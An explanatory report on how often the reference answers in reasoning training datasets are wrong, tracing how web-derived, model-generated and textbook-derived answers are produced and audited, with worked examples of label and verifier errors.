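# Reliability of reference answers in reasoning training data: web, model-generated and textbook sources

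## What a reference answer is and how training uses it

A reference answer is the answer that a dataset stores with a question and that training treats as correct. Developers of large language models collect tens of thousands to more than a million of these question-answer pairs, mostly in mathematics, science and programming, and use them to train models to work through a problem in written steps before answering. A reference answer is also called a label, and all the labels in a dataset make up its answer key. Checking that many answers by hand is expensive, so developers often rely on an answer's source (a web page, another language model or a textbook) instead of checking the answer itself.

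### One problem and its parts

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) examines fifteen test sets for errors. One of them, SVAMP, consists of elementary arithmetic word problems. In one problem, someone has 14 bags with the same number of cookies in each, and there are 28 cookies and 86 candies in total. How many bags of cookies are there? The correct answer is 14, which is given in the problem, but the answer key has 2, presumably because 28 divided by 14 is 2, the number of cookies in each bag. SVAMP is used to test models, not to train them, but the example applies equally well to training data.

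| Part | In the cookie problem |
|---|---|
| Question | 14 equal bags, 28 cookies, 86 candies: how many bags of cookies? |
| Reasoning trace (the written steps) | The question gives the number of bags directly; the totals of cookies and candies are irrelevant. |
| Final answer (the end of the response) | 14 |
| Reference answer (stored in the dataset) | 2 |

A dataset normally holds one reference answer per problem, and a program or model called a verifier decides whether each response's final answer matches it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, describe a common type of verifier that extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and uses fixed rules to test whether it equals the reference. Other verifiers are language models that read both answers and judge whether they match. For programming tasks, a set of tests usually replaces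 the reference answer, and the verifier runs the code against them.

Most verifiers of final answers ignore the trace. They pass or fail a response based only on whether its final answer matches the stored one, however careful or flawed the reasoning is.

### Text to copy, filter and key

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce given responses word by word. For a question $x$ and a stored response made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ (a token is a word or a piece of one), training adjusts the model to lower

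$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),$$

a sum that shrinks as the model gives each next token of the stored response a higher probability. When the response is the dataset's own solution, the reference answer is part of the text to copy, usually with worked steps in front of it. In the cookie problem such a solution might run: 28 cookies shared among 14 bags makes 2. The arithmetic is fine, but it answers a different question. SFT involves no comparison of the stored text with anything else, so training pushes the model towards both the false answer and the misreading behind it, however small a probability the model gave them before.

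Training pipelines can also use reference answers to select the responses a model learns to imitate. Distillation is fine-tuning one model, the student, on responses written by another, the teacher. Often the teacher writes several responses to each question, a verifier compares their final answers with the reference answer, and the pipeline keeps only the matches, a procedure called rejection sampling. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used it to collect about 600,000 reasoning samples for SFT, generated by an intermediate version of its own model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B among those trained with a similar overall recipe.

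If the key wrongly lists 2 instead of 14, the filter discards every response that ends in 14 and keeps those that end in 2. Suppose the teacher misreads the question and answers 2 in 5% of its responses, and it writes sixteen independent responses. The chance that at least one ends in 2 is $1-0.95^{16}$, or about 56%. In that case, only false solutions to the question enter the training set. Otherwise the filter keeps nothing and the question drops out, so the student learns nothing false from it but loses a good problem. A better teacher makes it more likely that the question is lost and less likely that a false solution gets through.

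Distillation without a filter uses no separate reference answer. The teacher's final answer becomes the label, and any errors in it pass to the student as they would from any other stored text.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no stored response. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term and describes the method as replacing the reward model used in earlier training, a network that scores responses, with a function that verifies them. The model being trained writes its own attempts, and an attempt earns a reward when its final answer matches the reference answer. For mathematics problems, *DeepSeek-R1* used sixteen attempts per question and gave each a correctness reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then makes attempts that score above the average for their question more likely and those that score below it less likely.

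If twelve of sixteen attempts at the cookie problem end in 14 and four end in 2, a correct key scores the twelve above the group average. With the wrong key of 2, the average is 0.25, so the four misreadings score 0.75 above it and the twelve correct attempts score 0.25 below. The wrong key adds no false text to the training data, since the model wrote all of it, but training now favours the minority that got the problem wrong. If all sixteen attempts end in 14, the wrong key gives every attempt 0, which equals the group average, and the question contributes no signal about correctness.

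The kind of error matters as much as its frequency. If somebody had typed 41 instead of 14, SFT would still train the model to copy the 41. But teachers and the model in RLVR would rarely produce 41, so those two uses would mostly waste the question. The 2 is more dangerous because a hasty solver would write it. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) studied the extreme case, an answer key made from the model's own earlier mistakes. In what they call a "confirmation bias loop", the model easily earned rewards for errors it already tended to make, which gave it little incentive to explore other solutions.

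A pipeline can use the same reference answer more than once. DeepSeek-AI rewarded attempts by comparing them with reference answers, then used reference answers again to filter responses for supervised fine-tuning. If a reference answer is wrong, training could in principle reward a mistake and then include examples of it in the fine-tuning data.

### Where reference answers come from

Provenance means where a reference answer came from and every step that changed it. A web-derived answer is one that somebody copied from a web page or a model wrote from the page's text. A model-generated answer is one that a language model produced without a source document. A textbook-derived answer is one that a person or program extracted from a textbook, often with a model rewriting it afterwards.

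Three science datasets illustrate the types. *MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu, 2025) cites NaturalReasoning as an example of answers from the web and Nemotron-Science as an example of answers from models. Its own TextbookReasoning has about 650,000 questions from some 12,000 university textbooks. None of the three fits its type exactly. A Llama model wrote the NaturalReasoning entries from web sources. Part of Nemotron-Science consists of questions from the programming forum StackOverflow with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3 added missing context and steps to the textbook answers. The larger MegaScience collection combines material from all three datasets. Such mixing is normal. *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, lists "publicly available textbooks and online repositories" together as the source of its science and logic questions for SFT.

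A reliable source does not guarantee a correct reference answer, because people and software can introduce errors when they process it. *CombiGraph-Vis* (2025), a set of olympiad problems translated from Persian, has separate error categories for a mistranslated answer key, a wrong guess by a person filling in an option that the original had marked unclearly, and a flaw in the official source. *RoBiologyDataChoiceQA* (2025), a set of Romanian biology questions, lists faulty parsing, answers made up by a language model, and mistakes in the original answer sheets as possible sources of error. In both datasets, a wrong letter beside a question could come from the examiner or from software that ran years later, and only the examiner's mistake would count against the source.

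### Four faults that look alike

When a good model's final answer doesn't match the reference answer, the model may be wrong. If the model is right, the mismatch has one of four other causes, and a score of 0 doesn't show which.

The reference answer may be false, as in the cookie problem. Vendrow and colleagues could repair such cases by changing the label and keeping the question. The term "label noise" refers to wrong reference answers, usually expressed as a share of all answers in a dataset.

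A reference answer can also be correct but incomplete. A question that asks for an integer whose square is 144 has two valid answers, and a grader using a key that lists only 12 will reject −12. Zhu and Kang found keys of this sort in a widely used mathematics dataset. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examines a harder case, an olympiad problem that asks for all pairs of positive integers $(m,n)$ such that $mn-1$ divides $m^2+n^2$. The key lists (2,1), (3,1), (1,2) and (1,3), but (9,2) also qualifies, since 81 + 4 = 85 and 85 is 5 × 17. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the general condition $m^2+n^2=5(mn-1)$, which is right and covers every pair. GPT-5 mini, acting as the verifier under instructions to treat the key as correct, marked it wrong. Every pair in the key is valid, but the key is still wrong because the problem asks for all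 pairs. Whether an omission makes a key wrong or only incomplete therefore depends on what the question asks for.

Sometimes the fault lies in the question, which may contradict itself, allow several readings or lack information that a solver needs. One problem in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions, starts with ten stalls of cows and later refers to the twenty stalls. Ballon and colleagues describe a problem that asks for the perimeter of a figure when $x=3$, with no figure attached. Its reference answer, 23, is correct for the original competition problem, but the drawing was lost when the problem was added to the dataset. GPT-5 replied that it needed the figure, and the grading model Omni-Judge scored the reply as incorrect. In RLVR, a reference answer like this would penalise the sensible response and reward a lucky guess. Vendrow and colleagues removed ill-posed questions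 from their cleaned test sets because such questions often have no simple correction.

Finally, a verifier can fail to recognise a correct response even when the question and reference answer are both sound. A program that compares strings of characters may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different. Harder problems produce less obvious cases. In one, the stored answer is the sum of $\min(n+1-i,\,2i-1)$ for $i$ from 1 to $n$, and GPT-5 reduced it to $\lceil n(n+1)/3\rceil$, which is $n(n+1)/3$ rounded up to a whole number. Omni-Judge rejected the shorter form, partly because it contained a rounding function that the stored answer lacked. Two mathematicians, with help from several language models, confirmed that the expressions are equal for every $n$. At $n=3$, for example, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 and the formula gives 4.

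Gupta and Joshi call rewarding an incorrect response a false positive and rejecting a correct one a false negative. A false reference answer can cause both on the same question. If the reference answer is 2 but the correct answer is 14, training rewards attempts that end in 2 and rejects attempts that end in 14. An incomplete reference answer mostly causes false negatives. Verifiers can also make either error.

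These distinctions matter when comparing sources. A simple count of mismatches would include false answers printed in a textbook, diagrams lost by a program, and fractions that a verifier cannot recognise, but only the false answers make the textbook less reliable. Zhu and Kang argue that verifier errors are often fixable engineering problems, whereas wrong labels at scale persist.

### The claim that textbooks are more reliable

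Fan and colleagues share the widely held view that textbooks are a better source of reference answers than the web or language models. They argue that answers from the web are becoming less reliable because "web content is now saturated with AI-generated text", and that language models hallucinate, producing fluent but false statements. They call textbooks "naturally reliable sources of information" because human experts write them with care and they contain accumulated knowledge. On this basis, they describe the reference answers in TextbookReasoning as truthful.

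The passage ranks textbooks above both web and model-generated sources but does not compare those two with each other. It therefore supports only part of the familiar ranking of textbook, then web, then model.

Each part of the argument also depends on something that needs measuring. AI-written pages lower the quality of web-derived answers only if dataset builders take answers from those pages and those answers are wrong more often than the ones people write. The hallucination rate varies with the model and the difficulty of the question, and a filter may remove many of the errors before training. Expert authors take care over the printed textbook, but models train on a version that other models have extracted and rewritten. Fan and colleagues reply that a model rewriting an answer with the source passage in its context should hallucinate less than one working from memory. This is plausible,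 but the size of the effect has to be measured.

The paper's evidence is mainly benchmark scores for models after SFT on the competing datasets. These scores are only indirect evidence of whether the answers are correct, because the datasets also differ in their questions and in the length and style of their responses. Fan and colleagues suggest that textbook answers could provide reliable rewards for reinforcement learning, but leave testing this to future work.

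## How web, model and textbook answers are produced

Dataset builders pass web pages, forum threads, lists of topics or scanned books through several language models in a row, and each model can add an error or leave one uncorrected. This makes it harder to test whether textbooks are more reliable than the web or language models than it would be if each dataset copied its answers unchanged from one kind of source.

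### Web pages

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) built the 2.8 million questions in *NaturalReasoning* from DCLM-baseline and FineMath, two public collections of pretraining text (the raw text used in the first stage of a model's training). They used no human annotation.

A single prompt covers most of the steps. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, reads a web page and scores it on four criteria: whether it poses a clear problem with enough clues to answer it, how difficult the material is, how technically correct it is, and how much reasoning it shows. If the scores are high enough, the model rewrites the problem as an exam question that someone could solve without the page. It then assesses whether the page contains a correct solution. If so, it extracts the main points and derives the reference answer from them; otherwise, it leaves the answer blank. The model produced an answer for 81.68%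 of the questions.

The first possible source of error is the page itself. Under the scoring rules, a page loses a point for significant technical errors but gains half a point if it has only "minor algebraic errors", and the model goes on to look for a solution if the page has any positive score for correctness. The same model then judges whether that solution is correct. If it makes the same mistake as the page, it will probably accept the answer. The later steps only remove duplicates and overlaps with test sets.

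Rewriting a problem can also remove details that its answer depends on. One of the sample questions from Yuan and colleagues describes five cards with letters and numbers on either side, and asks how many to turn over to test the rule that a vowel on one side means an odd number on the other. The answer depends on which sides are showing, but the question leaves that out. It still has a one-word reference answer, which presumably fits the cards on the original page.

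Some reference answers would be awkward to use as an answer key even if they were right. About half of the questions (50.9%) have a reference answer of ten words or more, and only 10.7% have a one-word answer. Yuan and colleagues describe the longer answers as typically a short summary of the page or "useful clues to answer the question".

NaturalReasoning also has a second answer to every question, a full response by Llama 3.3 for supervised fine-tuning. In a set of 12,349 science questions with reference answers, a model judge accepted 7,646 of these responses, or 62%. The remaining 38% isn't an error rate for the reference answers, because some of the responses may have been wrong and the judge was also told to fail responses with weak reasoning or missing parts. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the reference answers "may contain some noise". They also report that 98% of the questions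 are high quality, but that score covers only the questions and comes from the model that wrote them.

### Forum threads

Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) runs a forum where people discuss competition mathematics. A thread usually starts with a problem, and other users reply with solutions, hints or remarks. Any reply can be wrong, so a dataset builder has to decide which ones to believe.

In *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025) accept nearly every solution they find. They collected 1,076,712 forum threads and used a small Qwen model to keep the 478,337 whose first post contained a mathematical question. Llama 3.1 70B then extracted the question and the replies that contained solutions from each full thread. Forum users often skip steps that experts find obvious, so a larger Qwen model rewrote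 every solution in detail. Removing overlaps with common test sets left about 647,000 question-answer pairs for training, in a dataset called AoPS-Instruct.

None of these steps tests whether a solution is correct. More than 60% of the questions have only one answer, so there is no other answer to compare it with.

In one example of this rewriting, the problem is to find all natural numbers $x$ and $y$ with $2^{2^x}+1=17y$. A user pointed out that the remainders of powers of 2 after division by 17 repeat every eight steps, so for $x\ge 3$ the left side leaves a remainder of 2 and can't be a multiple of 17. The user then gave (2, 1) as the only solution without showing the remaining cases. Qwen's version works through them and gets 3 for $x=0$, 5 for $x=1$ and 17 for $x=2$, which confirms the answer. If the user had been wrong, the extra steps might have exposed the mistake or turned it into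 a longer and more convincing argument.

Mahdavi and colleagues did check answers in their separate test set, LiveAoPSBench. Two models rewrote each solution, and the pipeline dropped questions where their final answers differed. But both models started from the same forum post, so this check is better at catching slips in the rewriting than mistakes by the user who wrote it. Ten graduate students then reviewed 386 questions, a tenth of the set, also judging each answer against the original post. They rated 92% correct, 5% incorrect and 3% "no-answer", a label for questions where a definite answer made no sense.

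In the mathematics data for NVIDIA's *Llama-Nemotron* (2025), a family of reasoning models, only the problems and their final answers come from the AoPS forum. A Qwen model extracts both from the threads. DeepSeek-R1 then writes 16 solutions to each problem, a smaller Qwen model writes 64 shorter ones, and the pipeline discards those that don't reach the forum's answer. If the thread has no answer to extract, the most common answer among the generated solutions becomes the "ground truth". The dataset contains both web-derived and model-generated reference answers, and the pipeline filters solutions against both in the same way.

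*Omni-MATH* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024), a test set of 4,428 olympiad problems, has the most selective forum pipeline. Gao and colleagues looked for forum posts with a hidden section tagged "solution" or a final answer in a box. Following NuminaMath, an earlier dataset, they assume that such posts are more likely to be right. This is plausible, since someone who formats a full solution has probably put some work into it. But users can also put wrong answers in boxes, and the paper doesn't report how often these posts are right.

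Besides relying on this assumption, they dropped problems with fewer than three answers and problems whose answers disagreed. These filters and some formatting rules reduced 17,502 forum problems to 1,100. Judging by the counts in AoPS-Instruct, where no more than about 16% of questions have three or more answers, requiring three answers would remove most of a training set. Agreement between three users is better evidence that an answer is correct than a box around it, although later users can see earlier replies and may repeat them.

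Four annotators, two per problem, then compared the stored answers with the most frequent answers on the forum. Gao and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.7%, and 97.3% in a sample of 150 after removing inconsistent cases. These figures measure how closely the dataset matches the forum's consensus, so a wrong answer could still have counted as accurate if three users had made the same mistake.

The forum supplied 888 of the final problems. Another 3,242 came from competition websites with official solutions, which Gao and colleagues treat as guaranteed to be correct. This assumption is safer than the one about boxes, but *CombiGraph-Vis* has an error category for flaws in official sources.

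### Answers from a model alone

The science part of the Llama-Nemotron data has 708,920 examples. Some are question-answer pairs from StackOverflow. For the others, NVIDIA used one of its own models to define subjects and subtopics. Qwen2.5 models then wrote multiple-choice questions on each subtopic at several levels of difficulty, followed by variations of these questions.

NVIDIA checked the format of the generated questions. This check can catch a question with missing options, but not one with no correct option or two correct options.

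DeepSeek-R1 generated several reasoning traces for each question. If the question had no answer yet, the pipeline used the most common final answer as the label. For example, if six of ten traces end in B and four in C, the reference answer is B. This majority vote removes occasional slips but keeps any mistake that the model makes more often than it gets the question right. It also produces a letter when every option is wrong. Multiple choice adds to the problem because unrelated mistakes are much more likely to land on the same letter than on the same number. NVIDIA had removed multiple-choice problems from its mathematics data.

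According to Fan and colleagues, the pipeline then kept only the traces that reached the correct answer. When a question's label came from a vote, these were the traces that ended in DeepSeek-R1's most common answer. In the example, the pipeline would discard the four traces ending in C even if C were right.

False labels can also become more common when developers select difficult questions. Before the reinforcement learning stage for its largest Llama-Nemotron model, NVIDIA had a smaller model in the family attempt each question eight times. It then dropped questions with a pass rate of 75% or more, so that training would be hard enough. Questions with false labels tend to remain after this kind of filtering, because correct answers to them are marked wrong and they look hard. If 5% of labels were false and the filter removed 40% of the questions with true labels but none with false labels,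 the share of false labels would rise to about 8%. However, a question would look easy if its false label matched the model's usual mistake.

Fan and colleagues filtered the same science data by difficulty when they selected questions for MegaScience. They used the summary at the end of DeepSeek-R1's response as the reference answer. A small Qwen model answered each question sixteen times, and a larger one scored the responses against the reference from 0 to 10. They dropped questions with an average score above 9 as too easy and those below 1 as "potentially noisy". The lower cutoff should remove some questions with false labels, along with some that are too hard for the small model.

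NVIDIA's later releases use newer models and, for some questions, choose the answer differently. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) refreshes the company's existing science and competition mathematics data with two newer teachers, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and adds new data about long collections of documents. For many of the document questions, a model writes eight reasoning traces, the pipeline groups equivalent answers, and the shortest trace in the largest group enters the training set. For questions about company filings, one model writes five candidate answers and a larger model picks the best. Unlike a vote, this can select a correct answer that only one candidate reached, but it depends on the larger model's judgement.

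NVIDIA generated some of the new long-document questions from templates and a set of records, and computed the answers with database queries, so no language model had to work them out. A faulty template or record could still make an answer wrong.

### Textbooks

For TextbookReasoning, Fan and colleagues also crawled the web, in this case for PDF files of books. They removed those whose metadata marked them as restricted and used Llama 3.3 70B to sort the rest by subject and level. This left about 12,800 books at university level. They selected books by subject, level and copyright status, so lecture notes could be included as easily as a standard textbook.

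The pipeline converted the pages to text with olmOCR, a model that reads images of pages and can lose a minus sign or an exponent. It then cut the text into chunks of 4,096 tokens, or very roughly 3,000 words. Many textbooks print the answers to exercises at the back, so a question and its answer can end up in different chunks.

Llama 3.3 processed each chunk under two standards. The stricter one required a multi-step reasoning question and a full solution in the text. The looser one required only a complete question and answer, and it accounts for about 97% of the 945,683 extracted pairs. Under the looser standard, the model could also write its own questions. In mathematics, for example, it was instructed to convert theorems, propositions and definitions into questions. It was also instructed to include any relevant diagrams and "describe them if not visible", which could lead it to make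 up details.

Fan and colleagues argue that extracting existing question-answer pairs from a document introduces less model-generated content than inventing questions from it. That is probably true of exercises and worked examples. But when a model turns a theorem into a request to prove it, the model writes the question and takes only the content from the book.

The extracted pairs were often unusable as they stood because questions referred to equations elsewhere in the book and answers skipped steps. DeepSeek-V3 therefore rewrote each pair using the source passage. It was instructed to add missing context to the question, check the answer against the passage, correct it if necessary and supply any missing reasoning.

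This should catch many extraction errors, such as an answer attached to the wrong question, but it is much less likely to catch errors in the passage itself. If the book has a misprint or olmOCR has dropped a minus sign, the answer and the passage contain the same mistake, so comparing them won't reveal it. DeepSeek-V3 might detect the mistake using what it learned in training. But when an answer had no explanation, the model was instructed to add steps "leading to the given answer as a teacher would", which could give a wrong result a plausible derivation.

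Llama 3.3 then filtered out defective pairs. Its instructions were to reject a pair if the answer contradicted itself, the question referred to material that wasn't there, or the answer was missing or irrelevant. One example of a contradictory answer in the instructions gives 2 + 2 first as 4 and then as 5. An answer that gave only 5 would meet none of these criteria, although the model might still reject it.

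| Step | Pairs removed | Pairs left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extraction | – | 945,683 |
| Removing duplicate questions | 177,790 | 767,893 |
| Filtering defective pairs | 39,126 | 728,767 |
| Removing overlaps with test sets | 76,927 | 651,840 |

The filter for defective pairs accounts for only 13% of the fall from 945,683 pairs to 651,840, so the size of the fall doesn't show that quality control was strict. Most of the other pairs removed were duplicates.

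Fan and colleagues call the resulting answers "verified", meaning that DeepSeek-V3 compared them with the source passage. They describe the pipeline as fully automated and don't report having people check a sample of answers, either against the books or for correctness. The only manual inspection they mention concerns overly long solutions in the larger MegaScience collection. They argue that the dataset contains few low-quality items, citing better results from training on all of it than on selected parts. However, the full dataset was more than twice the size of those parts, so quantity could explain the result.

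TextbookReasoning stores worked solutions. Fan and colleagues had Llama 3.3 extract the final result from each solution as a short reference answer to compare with other responses. This extraction adds another step between the textbook and the reference answer.

### Source and author

Language models process all of these training sets before training, so "textbook" and "web" refer to where the content came from, not who wrote the final text.

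The mixing is greatest in the combined MegaScience collection. Fan and colleagues considered Llama 3.3's responses in NaturalReasoning too poor and DeepSeek-R1's responses in the science data too long, so they had DeepSeek-V3 write new solutions for both. DeepSeek-V3 had already rewritten the textbook answers, so it wrote the final text of nearly all the collection's roughly 1.25 million solutions, whatever their original source.

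TextbookReasoning and NaturalReasoning also produce reference answers in a similar way: in both, a model produces the answer while reading a document that is supposed to contain it. If textbook-derived answers turned out to be more accurate, the cause could be the books, DeepSeek-V3 or the extra checking step. Finding out which would require running the same models and checks on both kinds of document.

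| Dataset | Who wrote the question | Who wrote the answer | Check on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalReasoning | Llama 3.3, from a web page | Llama 3.3, from the same page | Llama 3.3 judged whether the page had a correct solution |
| AoPS-Instruct | A forum user | A forum user; Qwen 2.5 rewrote it | None |
| Llama-Nemotron mathematics | A forum user | A forum user, or models by majority vote; models wrote the steps | None on the forum's answer; models' solutions had to match it |
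| Omni-MATH (forum part) | A competition's organisers; forum users posted it | Forum users; GPT-4 reformatted it | At least three matching answers; annotators compared the result with the forum |
| Llama-Nemotron science | Qwen2.5 or a StackOverflow user | DeepSeek-R1 by majority vote if no answer existed | Agreement among DeepSeek-R1's own traces |
| TextbookReasoning | A book's author, or Llama 3.3 from a statement in the book; DeepSeek-V3 rewrote it | A book's author; DeepSeek-V3 rewrote it | DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the passage; Llama 3.3 looked for contradictions and gaps |

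## Error rates found by checking answers directly

Builders of large training sets rarely have people check a random sample of the finished answers. Most known error rates come from audits, in which people or strong models recheck answers that a dataset treats as correct. These audits mostly cover test sets, which are smaller and get more scrutiny. Their results range from no errors in 220 items to an exam in which nearly half the items were repaired.

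### How much a sample can show

Suppose somebody checks 100 random answers and finds no errors. The dataset may still contain many. If a share $p$ of its answers is wrong, the chance that all 100 are correct is $(1-p)^{100}$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/100}\approx 0.03$$

Among TextbookReasoning's 650,000 questions, an error rate of 3% would mean more than 19,000 wrong answers.

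*VeRA* (2026) applies this calculation to variants of competition problems, whose answers come from programs. Experts checked 220 questions with their answers and passed them all. For the 209 newly generated variants, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.4%. But variants of the same problem share a program, so one bug could make several answers wrong. Counting each of the 149 families of variants only once raises the limit to 2.0%. The same method did much worse at making problems harder. Of 2,299 candidates, 566 failed their first audit, although 454 of those passed after repairs.

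A second model can check far more answers than people can, but it will miss some errors. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test set based on long real-world conversations, has 1,533 stored replies. A model that had no part in building the set flagged seven (0.46%). The builders replaced two and kept the other five. They also read 119 entries that the model hadn't flagged and found no defects. By the same formula, up to 2.5% of the unflagged entries, or about 38, could still be defective.

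### Answers written by experts

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions, written by experts, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all of them. Outside experts judged the question, final answer and worked solution separately, and several leading models attempted each question eight times. Internal reviewers then weighed these results and confirmed an item only if they had positive evidence that both the question and the answer were sound.

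The reviewers confirmed 668 items without changes. For items that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the reviewers chose one or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired items and left 689 that the reviewers couldn't settle.

About half of the answers in the other 1,832 items were also valid, which would bring the total number of valid answers from 668 to roughly 1,600, or just over 60%. Among the items that reviewers didn't confirm at first, 37% of mathematics answers and 38% of biology and medicine answers were wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, fewer than 30% of the answers were valid, but reviewers marked most of the others as uncertain. Zhai and colleagues also cite a July 2025 estimate by Andrew White of FutureHouse, a research organisation, that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong.

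One of the corrected questions concerns speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. It asks how often the second model should accept the first model's tokens if the two models are identical. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because different routines on a graphics chip can produce slightly different numbers. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, the value given by the algorithm's formula. The original author had a practical point about hardware, but the question was about the algorithm.

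Models scored about 7–10 percentage points higher on the revised exam. On the items where reviewers had changed the question or answer, scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. We would expect such a rise if many correct responses had been marked wrong because of errors in the original keys. However, the rise is not fully independent evidence that the repairs were right, because the reviewers had seen models' answers and some repairs proposed by models. Scores would also rise if a repair wrongly changed a key to match the models' usual answer.

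Answer keys for ordinary exams have had less attention. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, used 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams. The study checked the original exam materials for any question where at most one model's answer matched the key. It found two wrong keys among the 25 questions from a high-school exam and none in the other two exams. The error rate across all 73 questions is therefore at least 2.7%, since the study did not recheck keys that two or more models agreed with.

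*Aryabhata 2* (2026), a paper on a model trained by reinforcement learning on science and mathematics problems, also reports wrong and inconsistent answer keys in the training data. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B solved each question once, and its answer matched the key for about 80% of the dataset. Four more attempts at each remaining question confirmed another 8%.

The 12% still unconfirmed at that point could include questions that were too hard for the model and correct answers that the verifier failed to recognise, so it is not an error rate. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses which found that 38.5% were correct and had been rejected mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. A match also does not prove that the key is right, because the second round required only one match in four attempts. On a question with four options, four random guesses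 would include the keyed letter 68% of the time.

### Written reasoning and formulas

Errors in the written steps matter too, because supervised fine-tuning trains models to copy them. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) studied P-FOLIO, a set of logic problems in which people wrote out each reasoning step and listed the premises it relied on. OpenAI's o3-mini translated each step into formal logic. A program called Z3 then tested whether the step followed from the listed premises by checking whether they could all be true while the step was false.

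Of the 386 arguments, 202 (52.3%) passed every check. Ansari and Liza warn against reading this as the accuracy of human reasoning, and the results for individual steps support them. Z3 tested 1,305 steps, of which 230 failed. But 191 of those followed from the problem's full set of premises, so the fault was usually an incomplete or mistaken list of cited premises. For example, one writer concluded that some German politician had belonged to two parliaments, citing the premise about the parliaments but not the premise that the man was a German politician.

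Ansari and Liza read the other 39 steps themselves. They attributed 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to the translation into logic and 7 to mistakes in the dataset's annotations. In one human error, the premise was that a Harry Styles song is not both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The writer concluded that it was neither.

The 21 errors amount to 1.6% of the steps tested. The true rate may be higher, because a bad translation can hide a mistake. In a sample of 50 steps that had passed, four translations were not faithful to the original. Ansari and Liza had also excluded 354 problems at the start because the dataset's formulas for the premises didn't support the stated answer.

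In other datasets too, written reasoning was less reliable than the answers it accompanied. Nearly a fifth of the written reasons in *RealCompanion* were wrong, while the second model disputed under 1% of the replies. Among the mathematics items in HLE that reviewers didn't confirm at first, 66% of the worked solutions were invalid, compared with 37% of the final answers. A correct final answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps before it are sound.

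Formulas and answers also conflict in MathQA, an older set of about 37,000 multiple-choice problems. The problems come from the AQuA-RAT dataset, and crowdworkers added a formula for solving each one. *MathQA* (2019) reports that experts judged 92% of these annotations valid in a collection of 500 problems. *A Diverse Corpus for Evaluating and Developing English Math Word Problem Solvers* (Miao, Liang and Su, 2021) evaluated the formulas for the arithmetic problems and found that 27% gave a different result from the stored answer. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) dropped about 30% of MathQA for the same reason, even though it allowed a margin of 5%.

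The 27% is the share of arithmetic problems whose stored answer doesn't match the formula, not the share whose answer is wrong. Miao and colleagues inspected a random sample of 30 mismatches. The formula was wrong in 20, the problem was incomplete or badly described in seven, and the stored answer was wrong or unsuitable in three. If those proportions held for all the mismatches, about 2.7% of the arithmetic problems would have faulty answers of this kind. Three cases are too few for a firm estimate, and the method can't detect a wrong answer that agrees with a wrong formula.

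The gap between the experts' 92% and the later results may come from a step that the original check didn't cover. MathQA's builders copied formulas to other problems whose wording differed by no more than about four words, and a change that small can easily alter the calculation a problem needs.

### Answers written by models

NuminaMath has about 860,000 problems, from elementary to competition level. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, used it to train a model to criticise solutions but didn't trust its answers. They had Qwen2.5-Math-72B write new solutions, scored these with a reward model, and kept the final answers that scored above a threshold, which left 452,000 problems with new reference answers.

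People then checked the selected answers to 100 random problems and found about 85% correct. With a sample this size, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 24%. At 15%, about 68,000 of the 452,000 answers would be wrong. This is one of the few error rates from a random sample of answers meant for training, but it applies to Qwen's answers, not NuminaMath's original ones. Tang and colleagues also tried a majority vote among NuminaMath's solutions and those of two models, which was less accurate than selection by the reward model.

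*X-Coder* (2026) checked 150 random tasks from its synthetic competitive programming dataset by hand. It judged 10% of the tasks ill-defined and 12.7% of the chosen solutions incorrect. The expected test outputs, which the pipeline had selected by vote, were also wrong for 12.7% of tasks. Nearly all of these errors (94%) occurred because the task specified a function but no input and output format, and the pipeline then generated tests with empty expected outputs. *X-Coder* added a filter for this pattern. If the filter catches every case, fewer than 1% of tasks would still have wrong expected outputs.

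Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) report a much higher rate in *MathDebugger*. They generated new questions from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and had three models of different sizes answer them. Two trained annotators independently labelled each answer before an expert review. Of 2,000 answers, 610 (30.5%) were wrong. The rate was 20% for questions based on GSM8K's school problems and 37% for those based on MATH's competition problems. Of the 610 errors, 317 were in logic, 232 in calculation and 61 in expression.

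Liang and colleagues built this collection to test error detection, so its 30.5% error rate is not typical of model-generated training data. One of the three models had only 1.5 billion parameters, and its weaker answers made the collection more varied. The final set also leaves out answers to faulty questions and answers with more than one type of error. Developers who use a strong model and filter its answers should get a lower rate, although the 15% error rate in Tang and colleagues' sample was measured after filtering.

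### Errors passed from one dataset to another

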